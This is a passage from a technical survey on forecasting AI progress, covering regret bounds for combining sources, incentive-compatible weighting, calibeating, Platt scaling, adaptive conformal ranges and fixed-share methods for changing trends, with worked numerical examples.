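The weight soon shifts to the domain experts, who forecast better and end with 98.5% of it. By the last question, the combined forecast is almost the same as theirs. Her total log loss is 6.89 and theirs is 6.21, so her regret is 0.68, just under the bound of $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Half of that regret comes from the first question.

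Yet her average log loss is 1.72, while saying 50% each time would have given 0.69. Under the Brier score, the aggregating algorithm's regret is also within its bound, at 0.27 against 0.35, but its average score is 0.65, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% each time. The guarantee holds, but the combined forecasts are much worse than saying 50% each time because both groups' forecasts were.

These four questions are only an illustration, not a fair sample of either group's forecasts. The institute highlighted them because progress had surprised the participants. The calculation also treats them as yes-or-no events that all happened, although the thresholds were taken from the results. It assumes that each answer arrived before the next forecast.

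### Adding bolder sources

A regret bound guarantees little if every source in the comparison set forecasts poorly, but adding a source can raise the forecaster's loss only slightly. If she adds one source to a pool of $N$ and gives all of them equal starting weights, her total log loss rises by at most $\ln\frac{N+1}{N}$, because the old mixture keeps $\frac{N}{N+1}$ of the starting weight. With two sources already in the pool, the increase is at most 0.41, however many questions follow. The table shows how an extra source would have changed her total log loss on the four questions, both with the actual outcomes and if none of the four events had happened.

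| Sources combined | All four events happen | None happens |
|---|---|---|
| The two groups | 6.89 | 0.73 |
| The two groups and a source that always says 50% | 3.84 | 1.07 |
| The two groups and a source that always says 80% | 1.99 | 1.14 |
| The same, with 5% of the starting weight for the 80% source | 3.84 | 0.78 |

The constant 80% forecast uses no information about AI. Including it at full weight would have reduced the loss by 4.9 when progress was fast and increased it by 0.4 when progress was slow. At a starting weight of 5%, the reduction would have been 3.1 and the increase 0.05. The reductions look larger in hindsight than anyone could have counted on in 2022, but the limit on the increase was known in advance.

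Simple trend extrapolations, which even the tournament's median forecast did not clearly beat, belong in the pool for the same reason. A forecaster might include several, such as one that extends the last year's growth and another that extends the last three years'. She should limit the number of sources, though, because with 1,000 of them and 38 questions, the log-loss bound is 0.18 per question, which could cancel out much of what a good source contributes.

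The best source may also change as progress speeds up or slows down. The guarantee described so far compares the forecaster only with strategies that follow a single source throughout. She needs a different method to compete with strategies that switch between sources.

### When sources skip questions

The basic method assumes that every source answers every question. Few sources of AI forecasts do, and a model released in 2026 could not have answered questions that closed in 2024. The usual solution treats an absent source as a "sleeping expert" and compares the forecaster with each source only on the questions that source answered. Chernov and Vovk prove that the same bounds hold, so under the Brier score the forecaster's regret against each source on those questions is at most $\tfrac12\ln N$.

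To achieve this, she acts as if each absent source had agreed with her. Under the log loss, her forecast is the weighted average of the sources that answered, so filling in that number for the others leaves the average unchanged. She then updates all the weights as usual. Under this loss, each absent source keeps the same share of the weight, and only the shares of the sources that answered change. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) describes how meteorologists can use the same method when some of their models have no output. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) notes that the method also works for a pool that grows over time, since a new source can be treated as absent until it arrives.

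V'yugin and Trunov allow a source to be partly awake. To forecast electricity consumption, they train models for particular seasons and let each model's influence fade gradually outside its season. Someone forecasting AI might similarly give a specialist in mathematics full influence on mathematical benchmarks and half on programming ones. Each programming question then counts at half weight in the regret against that specialist.

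The guarantee is weak for a source that rarely answers. In a pool of 100 sources, the bound of 2.3 exceeds 0.25 per question for any source that has answered nine questions or fewer, so forecasting 50% on each of those questions would give a better guarantee.

### When sources compete for weight

Sources may care about their weight because it brings them influence, reputation or money. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Good Judgment Project, which rewarded its top 2% of forecasters with the title of superforecaster and perks such as paid conference travel. The paper shows that a source can sometimes gain weight by misreporting its beliefs, even under a proper score.

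A version of their example for the aggregating algorithm has ten sources with equal weights. Nine report that a benchmark record will certainly not be broken, while the tenth believes the chance is 50%. If the tenth reports 50%, its expected weight after the result is 19.8%. If it reports 93%, its expected weight is 23.4%. Exaggerating loses it little weight if the record stands, because the other nine keep most of the weight whichever forecast it reports. If the record is broken, the others lose much of their weight, so a slightly better score gives the tenth source a much larger share.

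The trouble comes from dividing by the total weight. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) finds that, under the Brier score, sources have no reason to misreport if they care only about their weight before this division. Influence depends on the share, however. Freeman and colleagues therefore change the update to

$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\left[1 - \eta\left(\ell_{i,t} - \bar\ell_t\right)\right],$$

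where $\ell_{i,t}$ is the source's Brier score in that round and $\bar\ell_t$ is the weighted average over all sources. The new weights add up to 1 without any division, and each source's weight falls in proportion to its own score, at the same rate whichever outcome occurs. To maximise its expected weight, a source has to minimise its expected Brier score, which it does by reporting its true belief.

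One can read this update as a bet in which each source stakes a fraction $\eta$ of its weight, and sources that score better than average win weight from the rest. According to *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024), every truthful method in a broad class has this form.

The truthful method has a much weaker guarantee. Its regret bound is $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, so with 100 sources it takes 295 questions, instead of 10, to guarantee an improvement on always saying 50%. The difference may be smaller in practice. On data from a forecasting contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight, the truthful method had almost the same regret as a standard method with the same type of bound, though it did worse than exponential weights tuned for the Brier score.

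The method is also truthful only for sources that look one round ahead. A company that wants its system to finish a tournament in first place might plan further ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first no-regret method that is truthful for such sources. Before each round, the method picks one source at random for every past question and may give that source a penalty point, with a probability that rises with its loss on that question. The source with the fewest points supplies the next forecast.

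Regret then grows like $\sqrt{TN}$, up to a logarithmic factor, so the number of questions has to be much larger than the number of sources. The proof also assumes that each source treats the outcomes of different rounds as independent, which is false for a source that expects one new model to break several records at once.

The original bounds still hold if the sources are honest but can see the forecaster's probability before choosing their own. Perdomo and Recht obtain these bounds by defensive forecasting and note that their proof covers sources that respond to the combined forecast. This is useful for AI systems, which often start from a published forecast and adjust it.

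Language models can also decide for themselves how much weight to claim. In a mechanism from Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, each model submits a probability and a wager, and the wagers serve as the weights. If a model wagers $w$, it receives

$$w\,(s - b - c\,w),$$

where $s$ is its score (here, higher is better), $b$ is a benchmark that depends only on the other models, and $c$ is a positive constant. Whatever the wager, the model does best by reporting its true belief, even if it has changed its mind after seeing the others' forecasts. If it expects to beat the benchmark by $A$, its best wager is $A/2c$, and if it expects to do worse, it should wager nothing. Under the older mechanism that Freeman and colleagues built on, the best wager is either zero or the maximum allowed, so it reveals much less about how large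 an advantage the model expects.

Luo and colleagues trained language models to choose their wagers based on their internal states. The combined predictions were about as accurate as those of methods that set the weights centrally, on four sets of exam-style or research questions and one forecasting benchmark. The organiser may have to pay out more than it takes in, although it can limit the deficit in advance. Unlike the regret bounds, this mechanism relies on each model's own estimate of its advantage. If all the models underestimate AI progress, honest wagers will not correct the error.

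### Combining forecasts without seeing outcomes

All of these weighting methods need outcomes to update the weights, and in AI forecasting the outcomes may take years to arrive. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) show that a forecaster who knows her sources are calibrated can sometimes do better than each of them without seeing any outcomes.

In their example, two calibrated forecasters predict rain over a period that we can divide into three equal parts.

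| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Forecaster B | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Actual frequency of rain | 67% | 0% | 67% |

The last row follows from the other two. B says 67% only in the first third, so it must rain on two thirds of those days. A says 33% in the first and middle thirds, so it must rain on one third of those days taken together. The rainy days in the first third already make up that total, so it never rains in the middle third. No weighted average of the two forecasts could reveal this, because both forecasters say 33% there. Each forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.22, while someone who considers both forecasts together can score 0.15. A method with no regret against the better of the two could still miss this improvement.

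Calibration usually allows several possible outcome frequencies for each combination of forecasts. Guo and colleagues' method estimates how often each combination occurs, then chooses the actions with the best payoff in the worst case that calibration allows. Its regret against the best worst-case policy grows more slowly than $T$ if the combinations come from a fixed distribution. They show that no method can achieve this without that condition. If outcomes are visible, a forecaster can avoid assuming calibration by keeping separate weights for each combination, but she then needs many questions for each combination.

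Forecasts of AI capabilities meet neither condition. Sources raise their probabilities as progress continues, so the combinations of probabilities they produce keep changing. Most sources have also underestimated progress, so a forecaster who assumed they were calibrated would repeat their bias in her own forecasts.

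## Can a biased forecaster be corrected as results come in?

If every source underestimates AI progress, no weighted average of their forecasts can remove the bias. But as results come in, they show how large the bias has been, and a forecaster can use them to correct a source's next forecasts. She might change a stated 10% to 60%, or widen a range for a benchmark score. She needs only the source's past forecasts and their outcomes, not the reason for its errors. The source can therefore be a person, a crowd or an AI system.

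Some corrections come with guarantees that hold for every sequence of outcomes. For probability forecasts, the guarantee can be useful after twenty questions if the forecaster is badly biased and uses few distinct probabilities. For range forecasts, a tight guarantee over a few dozen questions requires ranges that alternate between very wide and very narrow.

### Replacing a probability with its own record

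Replacing each of a source's forecasts with its observed frequency would reduce the source's Brier score to its refinement, but nobody knows those frequencies until the last question resolves. Someone correcting the source can use the frequencies so far instead. When the source forecasts 10%, she forecasts the share of its earlier 10% questions that resolved "yes". The first time the source uses a value, she can forecast anything. Foster and Hart call this calibeating, because it beats the source's Brier score by roughly the source's squared calibration error.

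To see what she loses by not knowing the final frequencies, take the $n$ questions on which the source stated one particular value. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the $i$th outcome and the frequency of events before it, which is the forecaster's error on that question. Let $R_i$ be the refinement of the first $i$ questions, meaning the sum of squared distances between the outcomes and their average. Measured from the old average, this sum grows by $d_i^2$ when the new outcome arrives. But the new outcome also moves the average by $d_i/i$, and measuring from the new average reduces the sum by $i\,(d_i/i)^2$. Therefore

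$$R_i = R_{i-1} + d_i^2 - \frac{d_i^2}{i}.$$

The forecaster's Brier total grows by the full $d_i^2$ each time. No error is larger than 1, so her total exceeds the refinement by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i^2}{i} \;\le\; 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n \;\le\; 1 + \ln n.$$

The argument works for any order of outcomes, even if the frequency never settles down.

Suppose a source says 10% on twenty questions about AI capabilities, and twelve of the events happen. Its Brier total is $12 \times 0.81 + 8 \times 0.01 = 9.8$, and its refinement is $20 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 4.8$. The corrected total is at most the refinement plus $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{20}$, which is $4.8 + 3.6 = 8.4$. Using the simpler expression $1 + \ln 20$ in place of the sum gives 8.8. The corrected total is typically lower, averaging 6.2 if the outcomes come in random order and the forecaster starts from the source's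 10%.

Much of the extra loss comes from overreacting to the first few results. After a single event, for example, the method gives a forecast of 100%. Foster and Hart show that shrinking the frequency towards 50% cuts the bound on the extra loss to a quarter. The forecaster acts as if one additional question had already resolved as half an event, so after a single event she forecasts 75%. In the example, this lowers the bound on her total from 8.4 to 5.7. No method can guarantee much less in the long run, because for any method some sequence of outcomes produces an extra loss of nearly $\tfrac14\ln n$.

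A biased source's squared calibration error grows in proportion to $n$, while the extra loss from the correction grows only like $\ln n$. The table shows how many questions the source must forecast at one stated value before the correction is certain to help.

| Gap between stated probability and observed frequency | Questions needed, plain frequency | Questions needed, shrunk frequency |
|---|---|---|
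| 50 percentage points | 13 | 2 |
| 30 points | 50 | 8 |
| 20 points | 138 | 24 |
| 10 points | 716 | 138 |

The bound includes the extra loss once for each distinct value the source uses. Suppose the source in the example had said 9% on ten of the questions and 11% on the other ten, with six events in each group. Its Brier total would still be 9.8, but the bound for the plain method would rise to 10.7, so the method would no longer guarantee a gain. The shrunk version's bound is lower, at 6.3 for two values and 7.1 for four. But if a source were wrong by 20 points at each of ten values, it would have to answer about 240 questions before the shrunk version was certain to help at every value.

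If the source uses too many different values, the method can fail completely. Foster and Hart give an example in which the source uses each value exactly twice, and the event happens only the second time. The refinement is 0.25 per question, but the plain method scores at least 0.5. The forecaster can avoid this by grouping similar values, such as by treating everything from 5% to 15% as one forecast, but she then loses any information in the differences between them.

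Calibeating also treats each stated probability as a label. Suppose a source learns from its misses and starts assigning 40% to the kind of question that used to get 10%. Its earlier record at 40% comes from a different kind of question, so using that record to correct the new forecasts may make them worse. The bound still holds, but it depends on the source's refinement, which may be poor.

The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated, so another forecaster could calibeat them. Foster and Hart avoid this with a randomised method that keeps a separate record for each combination of the source's forecast and the forecaster's own. The same approach can correct several sources at once, but three sources with ten possible forecasts each already produce 1,000 combinations, far more than the number of resolved questions in any tournament about AI.

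In their later paper, Foster and Hart prove that the simple method works for every proper score that changes gradually with the forecast, but not for every bounded proper score. The simple method therefore gives no guarantee to a security team that acts when a forecast crosses a threshold, while the method that keeps a record for each combination does give one.

### Adjusting the odds

AI forecasting systems often use a simpler correction, which applies the same formula to every forecast. Platt scaling changes a stated probability $p$ into $p'$ by stretching and shifting its log odds:

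$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

An $a$ above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising, and an $a$ between 0 and 1 moves them towards 50%. A positive $b$ raises every forecast. For the source that said 10% when 60% of the events happened, $a = 1$ and $b = 2.6$ would correct the forecast to 60%.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a language model search the news and make separate forecasts, and a supervising model resolves their disagreements. Finally, the system multiplies the log odds by $\sqrt3$, which turns 60% into 67% and 97% into 99.8%. Alur and colleagues add this step because they find that language models hedge. In one case, the model's reasoning put the chance of a swimming record surviving any given week above 99%, but its final forecast was 97%, to allow for unknowns.

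On a set of ForecastBench questions from July 2024, this multiplier improved the Brier score by about 6%, from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Extremising the average of the log odds, which amounts to Platt scaling of a geometric average, gave 0.1085. Fitting the Platt correction to a different set of questions gave a smaller improvement, to 0.1104. The superforecasters' median scored 0.1110, so the correction moved the system from slightly behind them to slightly ahead, although chance could explain the final difference. Alur and colleagues found that the correction also helped the superforecasters, with a best multiplier of 1.72, close to $\sqrt3$, but that the AI system stayed ahead even after the superforecasters' forecasts were corrected.

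Extremising makes a forecast worse if it is on the wrong side of 50%. It would turn the example's 10% into 2.2% and raise the source's Brier total from 9.8 to 11.5. Forecasters have often given low probabilities to AI advances that then happened, and extremising would have magnified those errors. Not all language models hedge, either. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Such models would need a multiplier below 1.

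A forecaster can instead learn $a$ and $b$ as results arrive. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, update both after every outcome and bound the regret against the best fixed pair. If the source's forecasts stay between 1% and 99%, one version's regret in log loss over $T$ questions is at most $22B\ln(BT)$ against all pairs with $a^2+b^2 \le B^2$. For $B = 2$ and 40 questions, the bound is 193, while the total loss from always forecasting 50% is only 28. The bound per question stays above 0.69, the loss from forecasting 50%, until about 430 questions have resolved.

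The method does much better in experiments, though these used thousands of data points. In one simulation, conditions changed so much that the source's predictions became the opposite of the truth, and the method learned to reverse them. Even the best $a$ and $b$ can leave errors, because Platt scaling either keeps the order of the forecasts or reverses it. It cannot correct a source whose 30% forecasts come true more often than both its 10% and its 60% forecasts.

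Gupta and Ramdas therefore sort the Platt-scaled forecasts into ten groups and calibeat each group. On four real datasets, ordered so that the cases changed gradually, this gave the lowest calibration error of all the methods they tried. A randomised version also guarantees an expected average calibration error of at most $2T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ questions, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. This bound is 0.2 after 10,000 questions, compared with about 0.05 for Hart's method, which does not use the source's forecasts.

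For a short record, the aggregating algorithm from the previous section gives a stronger guarantee. The forecaster can treat a source's original forecasts and several corrected versions of them, such as those with $b$ equal to 1, 2 and 3, as separate sources. Her regret in Brier score against the best of these four is at most $\tfrac12\ln 4 = 0.69$. In the example, $b = 3$ turns 10% into 69% and gives a total of 5.0, so her total is at most 5.7. This is the same bound as for calibeating with shrunk frequencies, but it does not depend on how many distinct values the source uses. It does require one of the shifts to suit all of those values.

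### Ranges that widen after a miss

Forecasts of benchmark scores and dates are often ranges. The share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's ranges is called coverage, and for 80% ranges it should be about 80%. Conformal prediction sets the width of each range from past errors. Suppose a trend line missed ten earlier scores by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 percentage points. An 80% range for the next score then extends 8 points either side of the trend line, because eight of the ten errors were no larger than that.

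This works if every ordering of the errors is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability. When AI progress speeds up, recent errors are larger than old ones, so the ranges are too narrow. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove the condition by adjusting the miss rate used to set the range. If $\alpha$ is the target miss rate (20% for 80% ranges), the range in round $t$ is wide enough to have covered a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors, and

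$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 20% to 16%, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by one percentage point. Suppose the next score is 14 points from the trend line. With this error added to the list, the new range extends 10 points either side. Without the adjustment, it would extend only 9. The same method works for dates, with errors measured in months.

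The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the range includes every possible result, so the next forecast is a hit and $\alpha_t$ rises. If it goes above 1, the range is empty, so the next forecast is a miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. The sum of all the updates is $\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1$, so

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{miss}_t - \alpha\right| = \frac{|\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1|}{\gamma T} \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

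The table shows what this means for forty 80% ranges, starting from $\alpha_1 = 20\%$.

| Step size $\gamma$ | Bound on coverage error | Guaranteed coverage | $\alpha_2$ if the first range misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4.0 | none | 19.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | at least 37% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 73.5% to 86.5% | −20% |

Gibbs and Candès used the smallest of these step sizes to forecast the volatility of share prices, using years of daily data. Coverage over two-year windows differed from the 90% target by no more than chance would produce. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, this was true even during the 2008 financial crisis, when ranges without the adjustment failed. The same step size gives no guarantee about coverage when there are only forty questions.

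A step size of 0.5 gives a tight guarantee, but the ranges vary greatly in width. After a miss at $\alpha_t = 20\%$, the next two ranges run from 0% to 100%, and the third is wide enough to have covered every past error. Each further hit raises $\alpha_t$ by ten percentage points until the range is so narrow that it misses again. Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound cannot be improved much unless the forecaster knows a good starting value for $\alpha_1$.

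### Useless ranges with perfect coverage

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that correct long-run coverage does not make ranges informative, or reliable at any particular time. A forecaster who knows nothing about AI could get 80% coverage by answering "0% to 100%" on four questions out of five and giving an empty range on the fifth.

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rules out this trick by also measuring regret in quantile loss. For 80% ranges, measured on one side of the central forecast, this loss is 0.8 for each point by which a range falls short of the result and 0.2 for each point by which it extends past it. Suppose every score is 10 points from the trend line, and the widest range extends 100 points either side. Each full range loses $0.2 \times 90 =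 18$ and each empty one loses $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, for an average of 16. A constant range of 10 points either side loses nothing, so the alternating forecaster's regret grows in proportion to $T$.

An honest method can keep both errors small by adjusting the width itself. The forecaster adds $0.8\eta$ points to each side after a miss and subtracts $0.2\eta$ after a hit. If $\eta = 100/\sqrt T$, the regret grows only like $\sqrt T$, and the coverage error is at most about $1/\sqrt T$. For forty questions, she adds about 13 points after a miss and subtracts about 3 after a hit, and her coverage is guaranteed to be within 18 percentage points of the target.

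Low regret does not guarantee coverage. If every score falls a hundredth of a point outside the stated range, the quantile loss is almost zero, but the coverage is exactly zero. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, study a stricter standard, which requires 80% coverage at each range width. The alternating forecaster fails this standard because her full ranges always cover the result and her empty ones never do. Under mild conditions on the outcomes, meeting the standard is equivalent to having no swap regret in quantile loss, much as calibration is equivalent to having no swap regret in Brier score. But the forecaster needs enough results at each width, just as calibeating needs enough results at each probability.

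*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) finds a form of regret that does imply coverage. This form replaces the quantile loss in each round with a straight line that has the same slope at the stated width. The paper then adapts a method for betting and investing. The resulting method needs no step size and has the best coverage guarantee yet proved for a finite number of questions.

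Other methods still use a step size but choose it automatically. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), runs several copies of the method with different step sizes and weights each by its past performance, like the experts in the previous section. Bhatnagar and colleagues keep starting new copies and retiring old ones, which keeps regret low over every stretch of questions as well as over the whole record. In their tests on time series and image classification, their method gave smaller ranges and better coverage over short periods than earlier methods.

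Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* that comparing forecasters by coverage and average width is also unsafe. Suppose errors are spread evenly between 9 and 10 points. An honest 80% range extends 9.8 points either side. A forecaster who extends her range 10 points either side with probability 80%, and otherwise gives an empty range, also has 80% coverage, but her ranges extend only 8 points either side on average. Min and colleagues propose checking how much the range for the same question varies across repeated runs of a method. Quantile loss also detects the trick in this example, averaging 1.6 for her ranges and 0.08 for the honest ones.

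Even an honest forecaster has to choose between giving narrow ranges and missing less often. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) shows that if outcomes can come in any order, a method that keeps its ranges close to the shortest possible must miss more often than its target rate. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) finds that a strict limit on the number of misses leads to wider ranges even for a forecaster who knows the exact chances. For example, if she may miss at most eight of forty benchmark scores and has already missed eight through bad luck, she has to give a range of 0% to 100% for every remaining score.

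## What is guaranteed when the pace of AI progress changes?

The length of software task that the best AI models complete in half of attempts now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). In January, METR (2026) published three different doubling times for the same measure, depending on how far back the trend started. The last column shows how much each trend would raise the record in six months.

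| Models included | Published | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | January 2026 | 196 days | 1.9 times |
| 2023–2025 | January 2026 | 131 days | 2.6 times |
| 2024–2025 | January 2026 | 89 days | 4.2 times |
| Latest estimate | November 2026 | about 110 days | 3.2 times |

The new figure implies much faster growth than the long-run trend but slower growth than the January estimate for models since 2024. Part of the difference may come from the tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because old models' scores fell and recent models' scores rose. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has also warned since May that the revised set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But when *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed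 for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Epoch AI finds a similar change in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), also from Epoch AI, finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, with a trend two to three times as fast for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Several curves predicted the data about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

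### Progress and "yes" answers

The guarantees for yes-or-no forecasts depend on how often questions resolve "yes", which is different from how fast AI improves. Suppose a forecasting site asks every six months whether the record time horizon will at least double. The answer would usually be no on the 2019–2025 trend, where the record grows 1.9 times in six months, and yes on the other three trends. If the site instead asks whether the record will rise by at least half, the answer would usually be yes on all four trends.

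Question writers also respond to recent results. If they reset the threshold to match the latest trend, roughly half the questions will resolve "yes" for as long as that trend holds, whether it is fast or slow. If they write harder questions after a run of easy ones, the share of "yes" answers falls even if AI progress hasn't slowed. A forecaster therefore has to handle changes in the chance of a "yes", called breaks, that may come from AI developers, question writers or both.

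### Passing over four years and failing in the last

A regret bound that holds against an adversary also holds through any change in the pace of AI progress. Its weakness is that it only compares the forecaster's total loss over the whole period with that of a single fixed source.

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of 50 events will happen every year for four years. Ten of the events happen in each of the first three years, and 40 happen in the fourth. One of her two sources always gives a probability of 20%, and the other always gives 80%. The table gives total Brier scores.

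| Forecasts | First three years | Fourth year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Always 80% | 78 | 8 | 86 |
| 20% for three years, then 80% | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Always 50% | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 |

The single source that always forecasts 20% is the better one overall. A forecaster who copies it throughout has no regret, but in the fourth year she does twice as badly as someone who always forecasts 50%.

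The aggregating algorithm, which weights sources by their past Brier scores, would lead her to do almost exactly this. Each event multiplies the 80% source's weight, relative to the other's, by $e^{1.2}$, and each non-event divides it by the same amount. After three years there have been 90 more non-events than events, so the 80% source has a relative weight of $e^{-108}$. For the two weights to be equal again, there must be 90 more events than non-events, which would take another three years at the fourth year's rate.

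Calibration over the whole period also doesn't guarantee calibration in each year. A forecaster who said 35% on all 200 questions would have been perfectly calibrated overall, because 70 of the events happened. But her forecasts for the fourth year would have been 45 percentage points too low.

### Competing with a source that changes

A better comparison is the strategy in the third row of the table, which follows one source for three years and then switches. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes the general form of this comparison, which splits the questions into periods, picks the best source for each, and adds up the losses. The forecaster has to compete with that total without knowing when the periods begin or which source will be best in each.

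Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced a method for this in 1995, called fixed share. After each result, the forecaster updates the weights as usual, then takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of each source's weight and divides it equally among the other sources. With $N$ sources, no weight can fall below $\alpha/(N-1)$, so a source that has been wrong for years can regain weight quickly. If $\alpha$ is zero, the method is ordinary Bayesian weighting, as *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) notes.

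The proof treats every possible sequence of sources as a source in its own right, an idea that *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) sums up as exponential weighting with a special set of starting weights. Two sources and 200 questions give $2^{200}$ sequences, but the forecaster never has to list them, because keeping $N$ weights and sharing them out produces the same forecasts. A sequence with $k$ switches over $T$ questions has a starting weight of

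$$w = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\right)^{k}(1-\alpha)^{T-1-k}.$$

The first factor is for the choice of the first source, the second for the switches, and the third for the rounds without a switch. As with any weighted source, her regret against this sequence is at most $\ln(1/w)$ under the log loss and half that under the Brier score. The best choice of $\alpha$ is $k/(T-1)$, which gives

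$$\ln\frac1w = \ln N + k\ln(N-1) + k\ln\frac{T-1}{k} + (T-1-k)\ln\frac{T-1}{T-1-k}.$$

The first two terms account for not knowing which sources to use, and the other two account for not knowing when to switch. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) uses a slightly simpler version in which a source may "switch" to itself, so the first two terms become $(k+1)\ln N$.

In the four-year example, $T$ is 200, $N$ is 2, $k$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 1/199. Her regret in Brier score is at most $\tfrac12(0.69 + 0 + 5.29 + 1.00) = 3.5$, so her total is at most 35.5, compared with 50 for the better single source. When the break comes, the 80% source still has a weight of at least 0.5%. It becomes the more heavily weighted source by the time events after the break outnumber non-events by five, which takes about eight questions instead of three years.

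The next table gives the bound per question for different numbers of switches. Any bound below 0.25 improves on the bound for always saying 50%.

| Switches | 38 questions, 2 sources | 38 questions, 10 sources | 200 questions, 2 sources | 200 questions, 10 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The guarantee is useful with one switch, even over only the 38 resolved questions of the 2022 tournament, but with three switches among ten sources it is no better than the guarantee for forecasting 50% every time.

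The forecaster also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing how many breaks there will be. If she had set it at 5% in the four-year example, the bound would have been 6.9 instead of 3.5. She can hedge by running fixed share with several values of $\alpha$, for example four, and combining the resulting forecasts with the aggregating algorithm. Her total loss is then at most $\tfrac12\ln 4 = 0.69$ more than that of the best of the four.

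The pool included the 80% source from the start, when it looked absurd. A pool for AI forecasting would likewise need sources that assume faster progress than anyone has yet measured, and probably some that assume a slowdown.

### A bound for every stretch of questions

The switching bound still covers only the total. Adaptive regret is stricter: it is the forecaster's largest regret over any run of consecutive questions, compared with the best source for that run. Fixed share keeps this small too. Whatever happened earlier, every source starts the run with a weight of at least $\alpha/(N-1)$, so over $n$ questions her regret in Brier score is at most

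$$\frac12\left[\ln\frac{N-1}{\alpha} + (n-1)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

For the fourth year, this comes to 2.8. The 80% source scored 8 that year, so the forecaster's total is at most 10.8, less than the 12.5 she would have scored by saying 50% or the 26 by copying the 20% source. The same calculation for the first three years, starting from equal weights, gives 0.7, and the two add up to the switching bound of 3.5. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) notes that other researchers have used adaptive regret in this way to prove bounds on switching.

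A reader of last year's forecasts would want a bound that holds over every stretch of questions, but such a bound is informative only when the stretch is long enough. With these settings, the bound over ten questions is 0.27 per question, which is worse than the guarantee for always answering 50%. It becomes informative at eleven questions, so someone who answers five questions a year about AI would need more than two years of results after a change in pace.

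The Brier score makes these bounds unusually small. For bounded losses in general, *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) uses fixed share to bound the regret on every stretch of up to $\tau$ rounds by order $\sqrt{\tau\ln(N\tau)}$, even if the forecaster is penalized for each switch between sources. Bhatnagar and colleagues' conformal method gives range forecasts similar protection.

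### A rival that changes freely

An even stronger guarantee would be low regret against a rival that can switch sources on every question. Regret against a rival that changes over time is called dynamic regret, and no forecaster can guarantee that it stays low if the changes are unlimited.

Suppose one source always forecasts 0% and another always forecasts 100%. A rival who chooses between them for each question in hindsight can match any sequence of outcomes and have zero loss. If a fair coin decides each outcome, the forecaster's expected loss is at least 0.25 per question, so her expected regret over $T$ questions is at least $T/4$.

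One remedy is to limit the number of switches, as Herbster and Warmuth did. Another suits gradual change better. Let the rival state the true chance $q_t$ of each event, and limit how far that chance moves in total:

$$V = \sum_{t=2}^{T} |q_t - q_{t-1}|.$$

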